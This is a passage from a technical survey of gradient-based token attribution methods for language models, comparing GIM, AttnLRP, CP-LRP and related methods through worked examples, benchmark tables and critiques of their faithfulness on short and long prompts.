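- It halves the gradient at three products: queries with keys, attention weights with values, and the two sets of activations in a gated MLP.

Only GIM's temperature change is new. The halving comes from AttnLRP, and GIM and AttnLRP both use the constant divisor that Ali and colleagues proposed for CP-LRP.

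| Part of the backward pass | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | ordinary derivative | derivative at a higher temperature |
| Normalization | constant divisor | constant divisor |
| Products | gradient halved | gradient halved |
| Activation functions | output divided by input | ordinary derivative |
| Final gradient multiplied by | the embedding | the embedding minus that of a space |

GIM keeps the ordinary derivative of activation functions, so it can still lose signal there, for example at a SiLU neuron whose slope is zero.

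### Scoring a token against a space

GIM estimates what would happen if a space replaced the token. Its score for token $i$ is

$$(x_i - x_{\text{space}}) \cdot \tilde\nabla_{x_i} f ,$$

where $x_{\text{space}}$ is the embedding of the token for a space and $\tilde\nabla$ is the gradient from the modified backward pass. A positive score means that the token supports the output more than a space would. Plain gradient × input instead compares the token with an embedding of zero, which usually matches no token in the vocabulary. GIM scores have no reason to add up to the logit, so they are not shares of it.

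Edin and colleagues also replace removed tokens with this space token in their faithfulness tests, so the scores and the tests are based on the same change to the prompt. They use the same difference of embeddings for the other methods in the comparison, so it gives GIM no advantage.

The constant divisor introduces a small inconsistency, because GIM divides the space's embedding by the original token's divisor instead of its own. In a Llama-style model, if the original embedding is twice as long as the space's, the space enters the first attention block at half its real strength.

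### Why a higher temperature helps

The temperature $T$ is a number that divides every attention score before the softmax:

$$s^{(T)}_j = \frac{e^{a_j/T}}{\sum_k e^{a_k/T}} .$$

At $T = 1$ these are the ordinary attention weights. A higher temperature makes them more even, so large weights shrink and small ones grow. GIM uses $T = 1$ in the forward pass and $T = 2$ for the gradient on the attention scores:

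$$\frac{\tilde\partial z}{\partial a_j} = s^{(T)}_j\Big(g_j - \sum_k s^{(T)}_k\, g_k\Big) .$$

As before, $g_k$ is the rate at which the logit rises as position $k$ gets more attention weight.

To credit positions that carry the same information, like the two soldiers in the firing squad, the test must suppress them together. Doing this directly for attention scores would mean testing many groups of positions, and 10,000 tokens already form about 50 million pairs. Raising the temperature instead weakens all the leading positions at once, in a single backward pass.

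In the earlier self-repair example, the attention weights are 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and $g$ is 10, 10 and 0. Each of the first two scores is 3.2 higher than the third. At $T = 2$ that gap falls to 1.6, and the weights become about 0.45, 0.45 and 0.09. Lowering both of the first two scores by 1.6 instead would give the same weights.

The weighted average of $g$ is now 9.08 instead of 9.8. The gradient on each of the two important scores is therefore

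$$0.454 \times (10 - 9.08) = 0.42 ,$$

up from 0.098. Edin and colleagues explain the increase by the number of positions that have substantial weight. A higher temperature may bring in positions with a different $g$, like the third one here, and the gradients then no longer fully cancel.

Lowering both leading scores together by 3.2, their full lead, would give all three positions equal weight and reduce the logit by 3.1. The plain gradient predicts a fall of 0.6, while the gradient at $T = 2$ predicts 2.7. The second prediction is closer because halving all the scores puts them midway between their actual values and equal scores. Within one head, GIM's softmax rule at $T = 2$ is the same as integrated gradients with a single step taken at that midpoint.

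The higher temperature also reduces saturation. In the earlier example of a position with a weight of 0.98, the gradient on its score rises from 0.20 to 1.09 if one other position has the rest of the weight.

However, it does not reduce the share of the gradient on irrelevant positions, because the gradients in a row still sum to zero. In the first example, the third position's gradient goes from −0.20 to −0.83.

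### The factor of 1/T and the available code

"The gradient at a higher temperature" could mean the gradient with or without a factor of $1/T$. Differentiating $\mathrm{softmax}(a/T)$ with respect to $a$ introduces this factor through the chain rule, which makes the gradient in the example 0.21 instead of 0.42. The description of the method, recomputing the softmax at a higher temperature before computing gradients, is consistent with both readings.

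PyHealth, a software library for health-care models, includes an independent version of GIM that leaves the factor out. According to a comment in the code, this matches the function in Edin and colleagues' own repository. Leaving the factor out also makes the midpoint calculation more accurate. The predicted fall in the logit is 2.7 without the factor and 1.3 with it, and the true fall is 3.1.

The factor can affect the ranking of tokens because it scales only the route through queries and keys. The values keep the real attention weights. As in AttnLRP, values get half the usual gradient, while queries and keys get a quarter. In the example, the quarter reduces 0.42 to 0.104, close to the plain gradient's 0.098. AttnLRP would give about 0.025. GIM therefore roughly doubles the strength of the key route relative to the value route, compared with the plain gradient. With the factor of $1/T$,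 the balance would barely change.

Edin and colleagues also distribute a package for computing GIM scores. PyPI's *gim explain*, its documentation page, gives these defaults:

| Setting | Default |
|---|---|
| Softmax temperature in the backward pass | 2.0 |
| Scale of query and key gradients | 0.25 |
| Scale of value gradients | 0.5 |
| Constant normalization divisor | on |
| Baseline token | inferred from the tokenizer |

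The documentation lists no setting for the gated MLP, although the paper's method halves the gradient there too. If the package omits this step, its scores for Llama, Gemma and Qwen models will differ from those in the paper. GPT-2 has no gate, so the omission wouldn't affect its scores.

PyHealth's code also differs from the paper in that it sums the entries of each token's modified gradient without first multiplying them by the difference between the token's embedding and the embedding of a space. The PyHealth models have no gated MLP, so they don't need the third halving.

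Long prompts create a practical problem because GIM uses different attention weights for different parts of the backward pass. FlashAttention and similar fast implementations assume that they are the same. A program can avoid this by computing attention twice:

```python
def gim_attention(q, k, v, T=2):
    # ordinary weights: only v receives a gradient
    out = attend(q.detach(), k.detach(), v)

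    # softer weights: only q and k receive a gradient
    soft = attend(q / T, k, v.detach())

    return (0.5 * out + (0.5 * out).detach()
            + 0.25 * T * (soft - soft.detach()))
```

`attend` can be any attention function. In the forward pass, the two halves of `out` add up to the ordinary output and the term with `soft` is zero, so the output is unchanged. Multiplying by `T` cancels the factor of $1/T$ that comes from dividing the queries. This version needs extra computation but doesn't have to store the full matrix of attention weights.

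The modified gradients can also be used to rank a model's internal components, a task called circuit localization. On CMD, a distance measure where lower is better, GIM averaged 0.07, plain gradients averaged 0.08, and the better of two versions with integrated gradients averaged 0.07. Edin and colleagues consider CMD flawed because it penalizes methods that correctly identify components with negative contributions.

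### Many distractors

The example with three positions makes a higher temperature look better than it would in a long prompt, where thousands of distractors each gain a little weight and together can take most of the relevant token's weight.

Suppose one token has a weight of 0.9 and $g = 10$, while $n$ distractors share the remaining 0.1 equally and have $g = 0$. At $T = 2$, the relevant token's weight becomes

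$$\frac{\sqrt{0.9}}{\sqrt{0.9} + \sqrt{0.1\,n}} .$$

The plain gradient on its attention score is 0.90 for every value of $n$, but the gradient at $T = 2$ depends on $n$:

| Distractors | Weight at $T = 2$ | Gradient at $T = 1$ | Gradient at $T = 2$ | With the factor of 1/T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.49 | 0.90 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 0.23 | 0.90 | 1.78 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.09 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.40 |
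| 10,000 | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The temperature change doubles the gradient with 100 distractors but cuts it to less than a third with 10,000. The two effects balance at 729 distractors.

More generally, when all distractors have equal scores, $T = 2$ raises the gradient only if the relevant token's ordinary attention weight exceeds

$$\frac{n^{1/3}}{1 + n^{1/3}} .$$

This threshold is 82% for 100 distractors, 91% for 1,000 and 96% for 10,000. To get 96% of the weight among 10,000 distractors, a token would need a lead of 12.3, about twice the average spread that Veličković and colleagues measured in two Gemma models. At that length, the higher temperature would probably weaken the signal in most heads, though some have wider spreads.

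The effect is stronger for a token whose score has a fixed lead of 8. At 100 tokens, setting $T = 2$ raises the gradient on that score from 0.31 to 2.29. At 1,000 tokens, it lowers the gradient from 1.88 to 0.49, and at 10,000 tokens, from 1.77 to 0.05.

The temperature change can even worsen self-repair, the problem it is meant to solve. In the earlier example of a fact that appears ten times in 10,000 tokens, the plain gradient on each copy's score was 0.19, but at $T = 2$ the gradient is 0.05.

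The value route does not change with temperature, so a relevant token can still score well if the head copies information from it. But words that help the head find the right passage, such as "password" and "Hagazin" in the password prompt, lose credit. In long prompts, GIM may therefore behave more like CP-LRP, which gives the key route no credit.

This prediction comes from a simple model of one head, and nobody has confirmed it in a real one. Real distractors have unequal scores and nonzero $g$, and the final token scores combine many heads and layers. One could test the prediction by planting the same fact in prompts of different lengths and comparing GIM at $T = 1$, $T = 2$ and temperatures in between. The intermediate temperatures matter because, in the simple model, the temperature that gives the largest gradient for a token with a weight of 0.9 falls from 1.95 with 10 distractors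 to 1.24 with 10,000.

The existing choice of $T = 2$ gives little guidance for long prompts. Edin and colleagues based it on results from one model, Gemma-2 2B, on short inputs from FEVER (fact-checking) and HateXplain (hate speech detection).

### Comparison with joint suppression

To test whether the temperature change works as intended, Edin and colleagues reused the attention rows in which they had compared joint with separate suppression. They marked the 5% of rows with the largest gap between the two, where self-repair was strongest, and compared the plain gradient on those attention scores with the gradient at $T = 2$.

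For LLaMA-3.2 1B on FEVER, the gradient at $T = 2$ was consistently larger in the marked rows, and other models and datasets gave similar results. This confirms that the temperature change strengthens the signal where self-repair is strong, at least in short texts. These results do not show that the new values are proportional to the joint effects, or that the most important tokens move up the ranking. Enlarging all gradients equally would also have given the marked rows larger values, without changing the ranking.

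### Removing one change at a time

Edin and colleagues also measured how much each change contributes to faithfulness. The table shows comprehensiveness on FEVER as a share of the original output (higher is better). The last row shows the result with all three changes and the temperature raised to 100.

| Version | Gemma-2 2B | LLaMA-3.2 1B | LLaMA-3.2 3B | Qwen-2.5 1.5B | Qwen-2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
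| Gradient × input | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.53 | 0.43 | 0.47 |
| Full GIM | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Without constant divisor | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| Without halving | 0.10 | 0.49 | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
| Without temperature change | 0.39 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.66 |
| Temperature of 100 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.67 |

Halving matters most here. Without it, results get worse for all five models and fall below plain gradient × input for three of them. The constant divisor helps Gemma and the LLaMA models but not the Qwen models. Removing the temperature change changes the result by at most 0.03 for four models and improves it by 0.11 for Qwen-2.5 1.5B.

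BoolQ shows the same pattern for LLaMA-3.2 3B. Comprehensiveness is 0.72 with or without the temperature change, but only 0.49 without the constant divisor and 0.47 without halving.

At a temperature of 100, the attention weights are almost equal, so very little gradient reaches any single attention score. For a token with a lead of 8 in a 300-token prompt, the gradient on its score would drop from 0.83 to 0.04. Yet in the table row for this temperature, comprehensiveness on FEVER is about the same as at $T = 2$ for every model except Qwen-2.5 1.5B, where it is higher. This suggests that most of the useful signal on this dataset comes through the values, and the size of the signal on the key route makes little difference.

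Sufficiency, for which lower is better, is more sensitive to the temperature. For Qwen-2.5 1.5B on FEVER, it worsens from 0.25 at $T = 1$ to 0.31 at $T = 2$ and 0.47 at $T = 100$. For Qwen-2.5 3B, it is best at $T = 2$, where it is 0.41, compared with 0.46 at $T = 1$ and 0.48 at $T = 100$. Edin and colleagues conclude that the best temperature depends on the model and dataset, and that very high temperatures make the scores worse.

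They also added each change to gradient × input by itself. There were 30 combinations of five models and six datasets. Counting the results for comprehensiveness gives:

| Change added alone | Higher | Equal | Lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | 22 | 2 | 6 |
| Constant divisor | 16 | 1 | 13 |
| Higher temperature | 11 | 4 | 15 |

Many of these differences are small compared with the standard deviations, which are often around 0.1, so the counts are only a rough guide. Still, the temperature change alone has no consistent benefit. For LLaMA-3.2 3B, it lowered comprehensiveness on BoolQ from 0.45 to 0.25.

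Halving and the constant divisor work much better together. For the same model on BoolQ, the constant divisor alone left the score at 0.45 and halving alone raised it only to 0.48, but the two together reached 0.72. One possible reason is that a constant divisor restores signal that normalization would have removed, including signal that the products count twice, and halving then corrects the double counting.

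Full GIM is not always better than halving alone. For Qwen-2.5 3B on HateXplain, halving alone did better on comprehensiveness, scoring 0.83 compared with 0.63 for full GIM. Full GIM did better on sufficiency, where lower is better, scoring 0.51 compared with 0.61.

Halving also has the same weakness as in AttnLRP, since neither factor's share equals the effect of removing it. If a query from the question matches a key from the document, removing the document token can destroy the whole match, but its key gets only half the credit.

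### Doubts about the temperature change

Adding the temperature change to the other two changes improved the faithfulness scores for most models, especially Gemma-2 2B and the LLaMA models, but Edin and colleagues do not claim to have shown why. A higher temperature increases the gradient under self-repair, but it also alters backpropagation in other ways, and any of these other effects could be responsible for the improvement. One could test this by applying the higher temperature only to the rows that show self-repair, then only to the other rows, and comparing the results.

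They also could not explain why it sometimes hurt Qwen-2.5 1.5B. This model's gradients were about a hundred times as large as those of the other models, but there was no definite evidence that this was the cause. Size alone seems unlikely to explain it, because multiplying every $g$ by 100 also multiplies GIM's softmax gradient by 100 and leaves the ranking unchanged. The cause may be whatever makes that model's gradients so large.

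## How faithful the scores are on short texts

On texts of up to about 1,200 tokens, AttnLRP and GIM both find influential tokens much more reliably than plain gradients do. The two differ little, and which does better depends on the model. Most of this evidence comes from the groups that developed the methods. Later papers raise two objections to AttnLRP's rules, one of which applies equally to GIM.

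### Removal tests and answer localization

Achtibat and colleagues evaluated AttnLRP with the same tests in which averaged gradients proved unreliable. In the removal tests, LLaMA 2-7B classified IMDb movie reviews by sentiment or predicted the next word of Wikipedia text. The score is the difference in the model's output between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

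For SQuAD v2, the main figure below is the share of questions for which the top-scoring token was part of the answer. The figure in parentheses measures the overlap between the positively scored tokens and the answer, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Method | IMDb | Wikipedia | Mixtral 8x7B, SQuAD v2 | Flan-T5-XL, SQuAD v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.56 (0.35) | 0.60 (0.39) |
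| AtMan | −0.20 | 3.31 | 0.86 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.80) |
| Gradient-weighted attention rollout | 1.61 | 9.79 | 0.91 (0.40) | 0.94 (0.53) |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 | 0.50 (0.40) | 0.91 (0.83) |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 | 0.96 (0.72) | 0.94 (0.84) |

AttnLRP had the highest removal scores on both datasets, and its top-scoring token was part of the answer at least 94% of the time. On Mixtral, though, AtMan's positive scores matched the answer more closely than AttnLRP's (0.83 to 0.72). Gradient-weighted attention rollout weights each layer's attention by its gradient before combining the layers. Its top-scoring token was part of the answer as often as AttnLRP's on Flan-T5, and it came within about 10% of AttnLRP on Wikipedia.

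AttnLRP's advantage over CP-LRP may not come entirely from sending relevance through the attention weights. AttnLRP beat CP-LRP by 46 percentage points on Mixtral but by only 3 on Flan-T5. Achtibat and colleagues attribute the large gap on Mixtral to nonlinear parts outside standard attention: the softmax that routes tokens to expert layers and the gated MLPs. LLaMA 2 also has gated MLPs, which may explain part of its gap too.

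The answer test also assumes that the model relied only on the answer words, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate. In the password prompt, a high score on "Yin" would count as correct and a high score on "Hagazin" as an error, although the model needs both.

### Finding the subject of a verb

Grammar also provides test cases in which the token that matters is known. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model should give "are" a higher logit than "is" because "keys" is plural. Arras and colleagues built a benchmark of 29,000 samples from natural text, using a parser to mark the subject of each verb. They attributed the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms to the input tokens, and kept only samples where the model favored the correct form.

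They compared AttnLRP with CP-LRP (which they call LRP), plain gradients and ALTI-Logit, an earlier method that adds up each block's contribution to the logit. ALTI-Logit holds the attention weights constant and traces the attention blocks' contributions back to tokens, but it does not trace the MLPs' contributions any further. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens.

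| Method | BERT-base | BERT-large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama-3.2 1B | Llama-3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 8 | 8 | 28 | 28 | 24 | 24 |
| Gradient × input | 29 | 21 | 26 | 32 | 37 | 38 |
| Gradient norm | 78 | 56 | 59 | 58 | 28 | 28 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 87 | 89 | 69 | 61 |
| CP-LRP | 69 | 56 | 74 | 82 | 69 | 75 |
| AttnLRP | 78 | 64 | 71 | 78 | 88 | 89 |

AttnLRP was clearly best on the Llama models, where the gradient norm did little better than random scores. But on BERT-base the gradient norm did as well as AttnLRP, and on GPT-2 both ALTI-Logit and CP-LRP did better than AttnLRP. Arras and colleagues could not explain why the ranking changes between model families. GPT-2's negative logits are an unlikely cause, because the difference between two logits does not depend on their overall level. GPT-2's lack of gated MLPs doesn't explain it either, since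 BERT also lacks them and AttnLRP did well there.

These inputs are very short. Random scores put the subject in the top two 24% of the time on Llama, as expected if one of about eight tokens is relevant. In Llama-3.2 1B, only 39% of AttnLRP's positive relevance fell on the subject, compared with 22% for CP-LRP, 15% for the gradient norm and 13% for random scores. Most of the positive relevance therefore falls outside the marked evidence even before a long context dilutes it, although some of the other tokens may also have influenced the verb.

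The sign of a score does not help filter out irrelevant tokens. Arras and colleagues tried a rule that treats every token with a positive score as part of the subject and every other token as irrelevant. With AttnLRP on Llama-3.2 1B, this rule classified 38% of tokens correctly, while random scores got 50% right.

Known-answer tests also depend on correct annotations. An earlier benchmark of this kind marked the first subject in the sentence even when it belonged to a different verb. With those annotations, ALTI-Logit had a mean reciprocal rank of about 0.60 on GPT-2 small (1 means the subject always ranks first). Arras and colleagues measured 0.81 with corrected annotations.

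### AttnLRP and GIM side by side

*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (Edin, Christensen and colleagues, 2025), the revised version of the GIM paper, compares the two methods directly. It covers seven instruction-tuned models and six datasets, with 199 to 300 examples each, all of which the models answered correctly. The tests average the change in output over every possible cutoff.

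On BoolQ with LLaMA-3.2 1B, comprehensiveness was 0.18 for gradient × input, 0.20 for integrated gradients, 0.66 for AttnLRP and 0.69 for GIM. AttnLRP had no implementation for Gemma, which leaves five LLaMA and Qwen models for a full comparison. Averaging comprehensiveness over those five models gives:

| Dataset | Average tokens | Gradient × input | Integrated gradients | AttnLRP | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
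| Twitter sentiment | 78 | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| HateXplain | 314 | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| FEVER | 336 | 0.46 | 0.37 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| SciFact | 448 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.69 |
| Movie reviews | 930 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| BoolQ | 1,184 | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| All six | | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

Average sufficiency, where lower is better, was 0.64 for gradient × input, 0.58 for integrated gradients, 0.39 for AttnLRP and 0.36 for GIM. When each measure is counted separately, AttnLRP beat gradient × input in 57 of 60 cases. GIM, which was also tested on the two Gemma models, beat gradient × input in 83 of 84. All four exceptions were on Qwen-2.5 3B.

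Plain gradient scores tended to do worse on the datasets with longer texts, while AttnLRP and GIM held steady. This could be an early sign of the problems long prompts cause. But the datasets also differ in task, so the table can't separate the effect of length from difficulty or redundancy.

Of the 60 comparisons between AttnLRP and GIM, GIM won 38, AttnLRP won 14, and 8 were tied at two decimal places. GIM's advantage was clearer on sufficiency (21 wins to 5) than on comprehensiveness (17 to 9). AttnLRP won none of the comparisons on LLaMA-3.2 1B, and seven of its 14 wins were on Qwen-2.5 1.5B, the model for which GIM's temperature change often made the scores worse.

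Most of these wins are narrow. Only seven gaps are larger than both methods' standard deviations, and GIM won four of them and AttnLRP three. This is a rough check, because a standard deviation measures the spread of results, not the uncertainty of their average. If the spread is between examples, the uncertainty of each average is smaller than the standard deviation, and a paired comparison on the same examples could show whether the small gaps are real.

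Comprehensiveness is also a poor measure of the quality of a short list. Suppose that removing the top 20 tokens destroys the output under one ranking, while another ranking needs 60 removals. That difference would matter a lot to someone checking the top 20 tokens, but on a text of 1,184 tokens the two scores would differ by only about 0.03, because the average covers every cutoff.

GIM's largest reported advantage is in ranking a model's internal components. Edin and colleagues measured how well the components each method selected preserved the model's performance, averaged over selections of different sizes. GIM scored 2.13, integrated gradients 1.56 and ordinary gradients 0.93. This comparison did not include AttnLRP, so it is not evidence for preferring GIM over AttnLRP for tokens.

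### Results under soft removal

*Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) comes from a different group, but its main comparison includes neither AttnLRP nor GIM. Huang and Chan test their own method, Grad-ELLM, with their corrected form of soft removal, which keeps the same expected share of the text for every method.

In each layer, Grad-ELLM uses the gradient at the attention output to estimate how much each token's value vector contributes to the logit. It weights these contributions by attention scores rescaled to between 0 and 1 instead of the softmax attention weights, because a softmax can give nearly all the weight to one token. It then discards negative contributions and combines the layers.

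The table gives averages over five datasets for Llama-3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. Higher is better in all columns, including sufficiency, which Huang and Chan define so that lower is better.

| Method | Llama, comprehensiveness | Llama, sufficiency | Mistral, comprehensiveness | Mistral, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.779 | 0.427 | 0.499 | 0.365 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.768 | 0.493 | 0.507 | 0.461 |
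| Gradient norm | 0.878 | 0.500 | 0.490 | 0.467 |
| Gradient × input | 0.878 | 0.504 | 0.493 | 0.467 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.864 | 0.504 | 0.499 | 0.458 |
| Grad-ELLM | 0.919 | 0.487 | 0.520 | 0.454 |

Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness on both models, but its lead on Llama depends on BoolQ. Without that dataset, its average is 0.55, slightly below last-layer attention's 0.57. No method was clearly best on sufficiency.

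For Mistral, plain gradient scores beat random scores on sufficiency but not on comprehensiveness. Huang and Chan report that most methods beat random scores only when the expected share of retained text exceeded about half. This suggests that a few top tokens may not be enough to reproduce the output, but zeroing most of a text may also disrupt the model so badly that even a good ranking cannot help.

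### Different scores for the same function

The first objection to AttnLRP is that, when inputs are multiplied, it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) proves this with the example $y = x_1 x_2 x_3$, where the inputs are 2, 3 and 4 and the output is 24. One network multiplies $x_1$ by $x_2$ first, and the other multiplies $x_2$ by $x_3$ first.

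For $(x_1x_2)x_3$, the equal split gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the product $x_1x_2$, which then splits into 6 and 6. Grouping the factors as $x_1(x_2x_3)$ reverses the roles of $x_1$ and $x_3$:

| Method | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $x_3$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP, $(x_1x_2)x_3$ | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| AttnLRP, $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Leave-one-out, either network | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
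| Integrated gradients from zero, either network | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |

A method satisfies *implementation invariance* if it always gives the same scores to networks that compute the same function. GIM, like AttnLRP, halves the gradient at each product, so with a zero baseline it would fail this example in the same way.

You et al. also tested the effect in a small attention network that classifies images of handwritten digits. The network has no softmax, so it can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$ with the same result. AttnLRP's scores for the two versions had a correlation of 0.79. Integrated gradients gave identical scores for both, but those scores had a correlation of −0.37 with leave-one-out, so a method can score equivalent computations the same way and still disagree with the effects of removal.

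The objection is weaker for standard transformers, where the softmax sits between the two products and fixes their order. You and colleagues acknowledge that this rules out a direct test, and suggest only that standard attention may have the same problem. A possible remedy is to treat the whole product $x_1x_2x_3$ as a single operation, in which case AttnLRP's rule for a product of $N$ factors would give each input 8. You and colleagues similarly propose handling larger attention blocks as one unit.

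Still, the example shows that the credit AttnLRP gives a route depends partly on how many products the route contains. This is also why AttnLRP reduces the gradient more on the key route than on the value route, regardless of the keys' actual effect.

### Agreement with leave-one-out

You et al. also compared AttnLRP and CP-LRP with leave-one-out in BERT-base, using two sentiment datasets, the short texts of SST and the longer reviews of IMDb. For leave-one-out, they masked one token at a time and recorded the change in the logit. The removal score below is again the difference between removing the least relevant tokens first and removing the most relevant first.

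| Method | SST, correlation with leave-one-out | SST, removal score | IMDb, correlation with leave-one-out | IMDb, removal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |

CP-LRP agreed with leave-one-out much better than AttnLRP did on SST, but only negligibly better on IMDb. On the removal scores, AttnLRP did slightly better on SST and CP-LRP on IMDb. These results don't show that either method is generally more faithful in BERT.

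In the last row, leave-one-out had a lower removal score than both forms of LRP on both datasets, and less than half their score on IMDb. (The IMDb test removed tokens in blocks of 16, which may account for some of that gap.) A method can therefore disagree with leave-one-out because it ranks tokens better than leave-one-out does.

Redundancy can cause this. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", which together add 10 to the logit, as either would alone, and "nice", which independently adds 1. The logit is 11. Leave-one-out gives "superb" and "wonderful" 0 and "nice" 1, while a method that shares the credit gives the three words 5, 5 and 1.

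| Order of removal | After one word | After two words | After three words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest leave-one-out score first | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Highest shared credit first | 11 | 1 | 0 |

The shared scores do much better when the test removes two words, even though their correlation with leave-one-out is −1. Long reviews usually contain several words that express the same opinion, so leave-one-out is a poor test for them. You et al. likewise suggest that correlated words may be why CP-LRP improved so little on IMDb.

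The separate SST removal runs fit this explanation. Removing the most relevant tokens first gave an average output of 0.05 with AttnLRP's ranking, 0.22 with CP-LRP's and 0.33 with leave-one-out's (lower is better). Removing the least relevant tokens first gave 0.88 with AttnLRP's ranking, 1.00 with CP-LRP's and 1.11 with leave-one-out's (higher is better). AttnLRP was best at finding words that jointly support the prediction, and leave-one-out was best at finding words the model could do without.

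You et al. nevertheless attribute much of the disagreement to AttnLRP's softmax rule. When attention scores are large but similar, the weights are nearly even, and a linear approximation can inaccurately estimate the effect of removing a token. This is consistent with the earlier one-head example, in which adding the same number to every score moved relevance between tokens without changing the output.

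To locate the problem, You and colleagues switched off relevance through the softmax in only some layers. On SST, switching it off in the last six of BERT's 12 layers raised the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.22 to 0.55, while switching it off in the first six raised it only to 0.29. They conclude that the middle and later layers benefit most. But on IMDb, switching it off in the last two layers lowered the correlation from 0.25 to 0.20, and the highest value, 0.30, came from switching it off in the first seven to nine.

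A mixture of AttnLRP and CP-LRP may work better than either alone. On SST, keeping the softmax rule only in the first two layers gave a removal score of 0.95, higher than either method's, and a correlation of 0.53. On IMDb, the same mixture was no better than CP-LRP. Nobody has shown that a mixture chosen for one model would suit another.

The verb benchmark tests the scores without removing tokens. On BERT-base, AttnLRP placed the subject in the top two 78% of the time, compared with 69% for CP-LRP, so the softmax rule did not stop AttnLRP from finding the right word.

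### Relevance and token positions

The second objection is that LRP ignores positions. A transformer needs positional encodings to represent the order of its tokens. Some models, such as GPT-2, add a learned position vector to each embedding. Llama, Qwen and Gemma instead use rotary encodings, which rotate each query and key by an angle that depends on the token's position.

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LRP*, argue that these encodings should receive relevance too. Their method, PA-LRP (positional-aware LRP), follows AttnLRP elsewhere. When a model adds a position vector $P_i$ to an embedding $E_i$, PA-LRP applies the ε-rule to the sum $z_i$:

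$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\, R(z_i).$$

Suppose one entry of the token embedding is 3, the matching entry of the position embedding is 1, and their sum has a relevance of 8. The position embedding then gets 2 of the 8, which earlier methods leave out of the token's score.

For rotary encodings, PA-LRP treats the rotation as a factor in a product, so the rotation receives half the relevance of each rotated query and key. A token's final score is the sum of its embedding's relevance and its positional relevance from every layer, counting only the positive entries.

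In rotary models, AttnLRP doesn't lose this relevance. The rotation is a fixed linear operation for each position, so the ε-rule passes all the relevance back to the query or key. PA-LRP stops half of it at the current layer and assigns that half to the token at that position. At that layer, the position may already hold information from many other tokens, so PA-LRP could credit the token where the information was stored more than the tokens it came from.

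Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on Llama-family models, using two perturbation tests, generation and pruning. The table shows their activation score for the generation test, where higher is better.

| Method | LLaMA-2 7B, IMDb | Tiny-LLaMA, IMDb | LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | LLaMA-3 8B, next word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.779 | 0.803 | 0.365 | 0.559 |
| Positional relevance only | 0.771 | 0.788 | 0.374 | 0.557 |
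| PA-LRP | 0.796 | 0.806 | 0.377 | 0.562 |

PA-LRP was ahead throughout, but by small margins. It also had a lower error than AttnLRP in nearly all comparisons. One exception was Tiny-LLaMA's pruning test, where its error was 4.08 and AttnLRP's was 4.03. Its gains on LLaMA-3 were smallest for next-word prediction. Bakish and colleagues note that those texts were relatively long, which they think makes shifts in relevance matter less.

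Positional relevance alone scores well, which Bakish and colleagues see as evidence that AttnLRP overlooks an important signal. But PA-LRP's improvement over AttnLRP depends heavily on how it combines the layers. Without separate positive sums for each layer, its score for LLaMA-2 7B on IMDb fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Applying the same positive-only sum to AttnLRP would show how much of the improvement comes from positions and how much from discarding negative relevance.

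## Tests on long prompts and long reasoning

AttnLRP clearly beats plain gradients on short texts, but the long-prompt tests don't show whether it also does so on long ones. The password test, which used up to 10,000 tokens, included plain gradients but not AttnLRP. Pan, Liu and colleagues tested AttnLRP on retrieval tasks in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, the paper that introduced FlashTrace, but they have no gradient results to compare it with. They tried integrated gradients, which ran out of memory on most of the prompts.

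Their paper documents a separate problem with reasoning models. When a model writes out its reasoning before answering, even an accurate attribution gives most of the credit to that reasoning and little to the prompt.

### AttnLRP on retrieval tasks

Pan and colleagues used RULER, a benchmark that generates long prompts of adjustable difficulty. In its retrieval tasks, the model has to find several "magic numbers" hidden in essays. Its variable-tracking tasks scatter a chain of assignments (X1 = V, X2 = X1 and so on) through irrelevant text. A third task mixes the paragraphs needed for a HotpotQA question with unrelated ones.

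The description of the data mentions prompts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, but all the main results come from prompts of 1,024 tokens. Only the number of hidden facts or the length of the chain varies, so these results can't show a trend with prompt length.

Qwen-3 8B first wrote its reasoning and answer, and each method then scored the prompt tokens. Besides the recovery rate, Pan and colleagues report two measures that mask the prompt in 20 steps, 5% at a time, starting with the highest-scoring tokens:

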